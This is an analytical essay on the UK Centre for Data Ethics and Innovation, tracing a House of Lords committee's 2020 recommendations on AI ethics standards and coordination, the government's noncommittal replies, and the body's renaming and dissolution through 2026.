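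The CDEI could not require both kinds of equality, because a lender in this position could never comply. It could choose one measure for everyone, but this would impose the same idea of fairness on lending, policing and recruitment. Or it could require each organisation to choose a measure, publish the results and justify the choice. The second option is close to Taylor's method and would have been easier to defend, but it would provide less of the consistency the committee wanted.

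Taylor's warning about tests raises a similar problem. If a standard leads to a certificate, managers may stop checking a system once it is certified. Separate frameworks for development and use would help, because a system that met the first would still have to meet the second. The division is less clear for a system that keeps learning after launch, since its development never really ends. McDougall had told the Lords that checks on such systems must be "an ongoing process", and the standards could have required organisations to monitor results and review a system when its behaviour changed.

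Enforcement was a bigger problem. According to CMS, the committee thought that self-regulation alone might be neither uniform nor enforceable. Standards from the CDEI could make it uniform but not enforceable, because the CDEI had no legal powers. A firm could ignore the standards unless a regulator, a customer or Parliament gave it a reason to comply.

The members knew that organisations might not follow guidance. At Question 19 of the House of Lords Liaison Committee transcript, Clement-Jones asked whether central government needed better ways to secure compliance with its data ethics framework and its guidelines for buying AI. Gratton replied that both were fairly new and that "it remains to be seen what level of compliance we get". If officials did not know whether departments followed the government's own guidance, the committee had little reason to expect private companies to follow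 the CDEI's.

Paragraph 61 contains part of a solution. The committee wanted trained sector regulators to "assess ethical compliance" and advise their industries, so the CDEI could have written the standards and left regulators to apply them. But regulators can generally enforce only the duties that the law gives them, and the committee did not propose to give the standards legal force. It set a deadline for the training but not for the standards, so regulators might have finished the training before they had national standards to apply.

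In paragraph 33 the committee also gave the CDEI a more public role, leading discussion of ethical AI "both nationally and internationally". It said neither the CDEI nor the government should be afraid to challenge unethical uses of AI by other governments or organisations. The UK had joined several international AI initiatives but, according to CMS, the committee thought it had yet to take a leading role. Taylor had not mentioned any work abroad. Criticising another government is a matter of foreign policy and would have been awkward for a body so close to ministers. The committee thought the CDEI needed to be able to work independently. In 2022 Clement-Jones recalled that the committee had also urged a statutory footing for the CDEI, although none of the conclusions reprinted by ministers includes that recommendation.

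### Co-ordination from the top

The committee disagreed most openly with the witnesses who had praised co-ordination. It commended the government for setting up "a considered range of bodies" to advise it (paragraph 71), but warned against complacency and called for "more and better coordination" (paragraph 72). It wanted this to start with a Cabinet committee, a group of ministers from different departments, which would direct AI policy and the use of data and technology by national and local government.

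This contradicts Taylor, who told the committee that co-ordination between the public bodies was going well (House of Lords Liaison Committee transcript, Question 11). McDougall had been similarly positive, and Gratton had told Clement-Jones that government was "joining up really well". All three worked for organisations whose co-ordination was in question, so the committee had reason to discount their assurances. It also had evidence of slow progress, since the government had announced the AI Council in 2017 but did not name its members until May 2019. According to CMS, the committee could not see why this had taken so long.

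Other parts of Taylor's evidence support the recommendation. In answer to Question 13, he saw "a real benefit" in greater co-ordination and wanted central government to set clear objectives. He had also acknowledged that the CDEI's work overlapped with the Regulatory Horizons Council's. These answers are consistent with his confident answer to Question 11, because advisory bodies can talk to each other regularly and still lack direction from ministers. To address that lack of direction, the committee wanted ministers to take responsibility for co-ordination. In 2018 it had relied on the Office for AI, a unit of officials, to co-ordinate the new bodies.

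A Cabinet committee also avoided Dinenage's objection that other departments might lose interest if AI had a single minister. Clement-Jones had called this the most sophisticated argument he had heard against such a post. Several ministers would share the committee's work, much as seven had signed Dinenage's strategy for carers. However, a clearer strategy would not by itself give councils the resources that Kind said they lacked.

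The committee's main public message was co-ordination. UK Parliament's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report* (2020) opened with this and listed the CDEI's standards fifth among eight further findings. In the same notice, Clement-Jones called for the Cabinet committee and said that the government "must lead the way on making ethical AI a reality".

The Cabinet committee's first task would be to commission and approve a five-year AI strategy. Under paragraph 73, this would include considering whether the existing bodies and their remits were sufficient. Taylor had said only that the right long-term institutional arrangements would become clear over time, but the Lords committee wanted ministers to decide. It did not explain how this review would fit with paragraph 34, under which the CDEI was to start writing national standards at the same time.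 Ministers might have changed the CDEI's remit before it finished them.

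## The government's reply and what became of the CDEI

Caroline Dinenage and Amanda Solloway, the ministers who had given evidence in October, signed the government's reply of 24 February 2021. They told Clement-Jones that they took the warning about complacency seriously and hoped their answers would reassure the committee. Their answers on the CDEI could do little to reassure it, because the government had not yet decided what the CDEI should do.

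### The reply of February 2021

The committee had wanted the CDEI to write national standards, lead discussion of ethical AI at home and abroad, and challenge unethical uses. In the response published by DCMS, ministers neither accepted nor rejected any of these recommendations. They wrote that they were still considering the CDEI's future functions and would weigh the recommendations alongside the replies to the National Data Strategy consultation.

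The CDEI's remit was under review, so it was reasonable not to give it a large new task. But writing standards for companies did not obviously fall under any of the three functions the government had already proposed for it, and ministers did not say who else would write the standards. They pointed instead to existing guidance for the public sector, which the committee had already judged inadequate for the country as a whole.

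Ministers also cited the CDEI's review of algorithmic bias, published three weeks before the committee's report. SCL's *CDEI* (2020) reports that the review contained formal recommendations to the government and advice for regulators and industry. According to the article's headline, algorithmic bias could not be separated from biased decision-making more broadly. The review could have been a starting point for the first of the committee's two frameworks, which was meant to deal with prejudice and bias. Ministers did not make that connection and promised to respond to the review "in due course".

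Related work on equality law was also delayed. The Equality and Human Rights Commission held initial meetings with the CDEI and the Alan Turing Institute in February 2020 about guidance for public bodies using AI, then put the project on hold. More than a year later, ministers said in DCMS's *Government Response to the Committee on Standards in Public Life’s 2020 Report* (2021) that the commission would write the guidance in the next financial year.

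The government referred the proposed training course for regulators to a working group of 32 regulators and other organisations. A sub-group chaired by the ICO, with the CDEI as an active member, would identify gaps, consider training needs and make recommendations. Ministers wrote that this work "may result" in a course, but they did not accept the committee's deadline of July 2021.

Ministers were also noncommittal about a Cabinet committee. DCMS and BEIS shared responsibility for AI policy, while the Government Digital Service, which answered to a Cabinet Office minister, handled the use of AI within government. They presented this division as a strength, as Dinenage had done at the hearing. Ministers were considering a proposal from the AI Council for a national AI strategy, and said that such a strategy would look at governance, including at Cabinet committee level.

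The law firm Slaughter and May, in *UK government non-committal on Select Committee's recommendations regarding AI*, observed that ministers tended to acknowledge existing initiatives rather than offer new commitments. This is mostly fair, but one modest promise in the reply did produce results. The government said that the Government Digital Service would explore a way to make the public sector's use of algorithms more transparent.

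### The dispute over a statutory footing

The review also considered whether Parliament should establish the CDEI in law. Ministers had promised this in 2018, and by 2020 the people pressing them to keep that promise had different reasons for wanting it.

According to Parallel Parliament, Clement-Jones told the Lords on 9 September 2020 that the "A-level algorithm fiasco" had hugely damaged trust in the government's use of AI. He wanted a statutory CDEI and a proper mechanism to ensure that government services complied with ethical standards.

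In February 2020, the Committee on Standards in Public Life argued that a new AI regulator would overlap with existing ones, but that the existing regulators were unlikely to cope without guidance from a central body. Legal Futures reported that the committee thought the CDEI could be that body and supported putting it on a statutory footing to safeguard its independence.

These aims call for different laws. An adviser needs protection from ministers who dislike its advice, but a body that secures compliance also needs powers, or at least a regulator willing to act on its findings. There is also the problem of whom an independent statutory body would be accountable to, which a member of the former AI committee had mentioned when peers debated the UK government's plans in November 2018.

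The government took 15 months to answer the Committee on Standards in Public Life. In the reply, dated 19 May 2021, DCMS said that officials would advise ministers on the CDEI's functions and governance "in April 2021", although that month had already passed. DCMS also described the three planned functions more fully. First, the CDEI would look ahead for barriers to ethical innovation and track public attitudes. Second, it would help organisations overcome particular problems and spread the methods that worked. Third, it would give more practical support to the technical development of possible interventions.

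Lord Evans's committee had wanted the CDEI to find regulatory gaps, but ministers gave that job to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. The forum's members had legal powers that the CDEI lacked. However, the forum's remit was digital markets, so it was not well placed to notice gaps in areas such as police use of AI.

Taylor's time at the CDEI also ended with the review. In May 2021, seven months after the hearing, the government was recruiting a new chair and a "refreshed board" to lead the centre in its next phase, according to Computer Weekly. That month, the CDEI's *Supporting new approaches to enable trustworthy data sharing and improve data access* (2021) stated that DCMS would give more detail on the centre's functions and statutory status in the coming period.

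In a statement that Parallel Parliament (2021) dates to 10 September, ministers said that the CDEI's status as an expert committee was "adequate", given its new objectives and activities, and that they did not plan to put it on a statutory footing "at this time". The CDEI would not report separately to Parliament either. According to the text published by UK Parliament, Parliament would scrutinise it in the same way as any other part of the department's work.

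Ministers rejected both new legal powers for the CDEI and a separate report to Parliament. Their argument about powers was reasonable, because the CDEI was running pilots with willing partners in areas such as local government, transport, recruitment and social care, and did not need an Act of Parliament to do so. But that argument did not settle the question of independence. A body that works closely with a department may need more protection if it is also supposed to criticise that department, and a separate report to Parliament would have provided some protection without new legal powers.

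When he opened the Lords debate in May 2022, Clement-Jones said the committee had called for the CDEI to be put on a statutory footing (Parallel Parliament, 2022). The committee's numbered conclusions contain no such call. According to CMS, which summarised the body of the report as well as its conclusions, the committee noted only that the CDEI needed to work effectively and independently. CMS attributes the call for a statutory footing to the Committee on Standards in Public Life.

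The most likely explanation is that Clement-Jones confused the committee's position with that of Evans's committee, or with his own from September 2020. The body of the report may still have contained a supporting remark that CMS did not mention. But the committee did not make it a formal recommendation, so ministers had no request from the Lords to accept or refuse.

### What came in place of national standards

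The CDEI did not publish the two frameworks. By the 2022 debate, it and other bodies had produced several pieces of work on some of the same topics.

The CDEI's *Roadmap to an Effective AI Assurance Ecosystem* grew out of the work on audit and monitoring that Taylor had described to the Lords. Evans said in the debate that it offered "realistic and nuanced guidance" and that independent assurance would be essential. He asked how confident the government was that the guidance would reach the firms selling assurance services. Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay, answering for the government, called the roadmap a world first but did not answer the question.

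Another was a standard for algorithmic transparency in the public sector, which followed from the promise in the February 2021 reply. The CDEI developed it with the Central Digital and Data Office, a new unit leading on digital matters across government. It was the closest the CDEI came to producing a national standard, but it was much narrower than the committee had wanted. It covered only what public bodies disclosed about their algorithms and did not apply to private companies.

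Clement-Jones complained that there appeared to be no mechanism to make central or local government comply, and little transparency in the form of a public register. He said the Home Office appeared to be "still a law unto itself". Lorna Gratton had told him at the hearing that compliance with existing guidance remained to be seen, and he evidently thought it was still uncertain.

Evans's committee had also wanted something firmer, recommending that public bodies be required to assess AI's effect on public standards and publish the results. In reply, ministers had cited the Data Ethics Framework, which gave project teams questions to answer and a simple scoring system showing where they needed more work. The framework is much closer to the method Taylor described in October 2020 than to the standards the Lords requested. It can help a team that wants to behave well, but teams score themselves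 and can give themselves higher scores than they deserve.

The Alan Turing Institute was to lead work on standards through a new AI Standards Hub. Clement-Jones hoped it would quickly take up how to regulate high-risk uses. Lord Bilimoria, president of the employers' organisation the CBI, said that businesses' needs varied by sector, so standards had to be specific to sectors and focused on particular uses. Lord St John of Bletso, who had questioned Taylor at the hearing, thought it was difficult to apply standards to a constantly evolving technology. These are serious objections to a single national standard, but they weaken the committee's proposal less if the frameworks set general duties, such as continued monitoring, and leave the details to each industry.

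In practice, the CDEI worked sector by sector. Parkinson said it had spent the past year helping the Ministry of Defence develop ethical principles for military AI, and had also worked with the government's centre for self-driving vehicles. This resembles Carly Kind's advice to examine ethics through particular uses. The CDEI's work abroad was similarly practical, and less confrontational than the committee had wanted. Parkinson gave the example of a planned prize competition with the United States for technologies that protect privacy.

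Parkinson said that the CDEI led the government's work on "trustworthy innovation", and praised its research on public attitudes, which had found that people tended to focus on bad experiences of data use. The CDEI and the Office for AI were also sharing advice across government on how to explain AI clearly, which partly met the committee's request for better public communication.

Croft, a founding member of the CDEI's board who had by then served on it for three years, was less satisfied. He said in the debate that the government had a key role in co-ordinating the governance of AI across different fields, but that the country did not yet have a "robust co-ordinating body", which was an admission that the CDEI had not become one.

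### Regulators, data trusts and the Cabinet committee

The regulators' course got a little further than the first reply had suggested. In May 2021 ministers said that the ICO, the Alan Turing Institute, the CDEI and the Office for AI had agreed to "develop, roll out and monitor" training for regulators, but did not mention the July deadline. In the debate ten months after that deadline, Clement-Jones praised the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's members for building expertise in auditing algorithms, but neither he nor Parkinson mentioned a course. It seems unlikely that the ICO delivered one as and when the committee wanted, though regulators may have received other training.

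Data trusts advanced slowly, and a handful of pilots did little to change the low use that Taylor had complained of. The February 2021 reply had cited pilots, a project on the legal structure of data trusts involving the AI Council and the Ada Lovelace Institute, and £2.6 million for a scheme to explore how data trusts and other forms of sharing could help detect online harms. In 2022 Clement-Jones still saw "too little recent progress" and wanted urgent guidance on the legal structures. Parkinson replied that researchers at Cambridge were setting up pilots for health and community data, and that the Office for AI had spent more than £1 million on two research projects.

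The government published its National AI Strategy in September 2021, with plans for investment, for spreading AI through the economy and for governance. The committee had asked for a five-year strategy, and this one looked ahead ten years. The AI Council had also called for a strategy in January 2021, so it cannot be credited to the Lords alone. Ministers did not create the Cabinet committee that was supposed to commission the strategy, and Clement-Jones told the 2022 debate that the government still needed a mechanism for co-ordination and compliance "at the highest level". The committee had also wanted the strategy to review the existing bodies, but ministers announced their decision on the CDEI's status separately in September 2021.

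The preference for sector regulators lasted longest. In 2022 Parkinson said the government was considering whether regulators needed shared principles, and it later adopted this approach. In January 2026 Lord Leong, a spokesman for the Labour government, described a system in which existing regulators applied "cross-cutting principles such as safety, fairness and transparency" to the risks in their own sectors, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This system keeps paragraph 60's reliance on sector regulators but gives them common aims, which the committee had hoped the CDEI's standards would provide.

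Some peers wanted to put those aims into law. In a debate on 4 June 2026, one called for legislation to give principles including transparency, accountability and assurance a statutory footing, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). The speaker argued that clear rules had helped the telecommunications industry to grow and could do the same for AI. Peers had earlier sought a statutory footing for the CDEI itself, which no longer existed by 2026.

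### The end of the CDEI

The CDEI lost its separate identity in stages. In 2023 it moved from DCMS to the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and the press reported that the government had disbanded its advisory board. The CDEI's staff were civil servants, so what independence it had came from the board's outside experts. Without them, it was hard to distinguish from any other part of the department.

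On 6 February 2024 the government renamed the CDEI the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. In *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, DSIT said the new name reflected the unit's mission more accurately, and described it as a "directorate" developing tools to help the public and private sectors adopt AI responsibly. Ian Murray, a DSIT minister, later told Parliament that the name change had not altered the remit, although the functions had evolved since 2018 (Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025)). Even so, the emphasis had moved a long way from analysing risks and looking for gaps in regulation, which came first in the 2018 terms of reference, to helping people use the technology, the focus of the 2024 notice.

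The renamed unit was small, with about 33 full-time equivalent staff at the end of March 2024. That month it published a Responsible AI Toolkit, which Slaughter and May's *This is not a drill* describes as a repository for guidance and research on developing and using AI responsibly. The toolkit was still not the national standard that the Lords had requested.

The unit lasted less than a year under its new name. On 22 January 2025 the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) announced that the unit's work would move into an expanded Government Digital Service and a new AI Opportunities Unit, both within DSIT, and that its blog would close. Murray listed algorithmic transparency, privacy-enhancing technologies and advice to the public sector on responsible AI among the work DSIT had kept (Parallel Parliament's *Innovation* (2025)).

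Another ministerial answer said more bluntly that DSIT had "disbanded" the unit as a distinct directorate and moved its functions into other policy teams, according to Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*. The same answer said that the unit's functions were not directly equivalent to those of the Government Digital Service. Parliament could no longer look at one body's staff and output, which makes it difficult to tell how much of the work continued.

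The Act promised in 2018 would not have guaranteed the CDEI's survival, but ministers would have had to defend its abolition in Parliament.

In July 2026 the government abolished DSIT and divided its responsibilities between a new business and science department, DCMS and the Cabinet Office, according to the official page for the *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*. The government argued in its *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* (2026) that technology was a foundation for industry, culture and public services rather than a separate sector. This echoed Dinenage's case in 2020 against a dedicated AI minister. The reorganisation nevertheless included an AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who would work from the Cabinet Office, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*.
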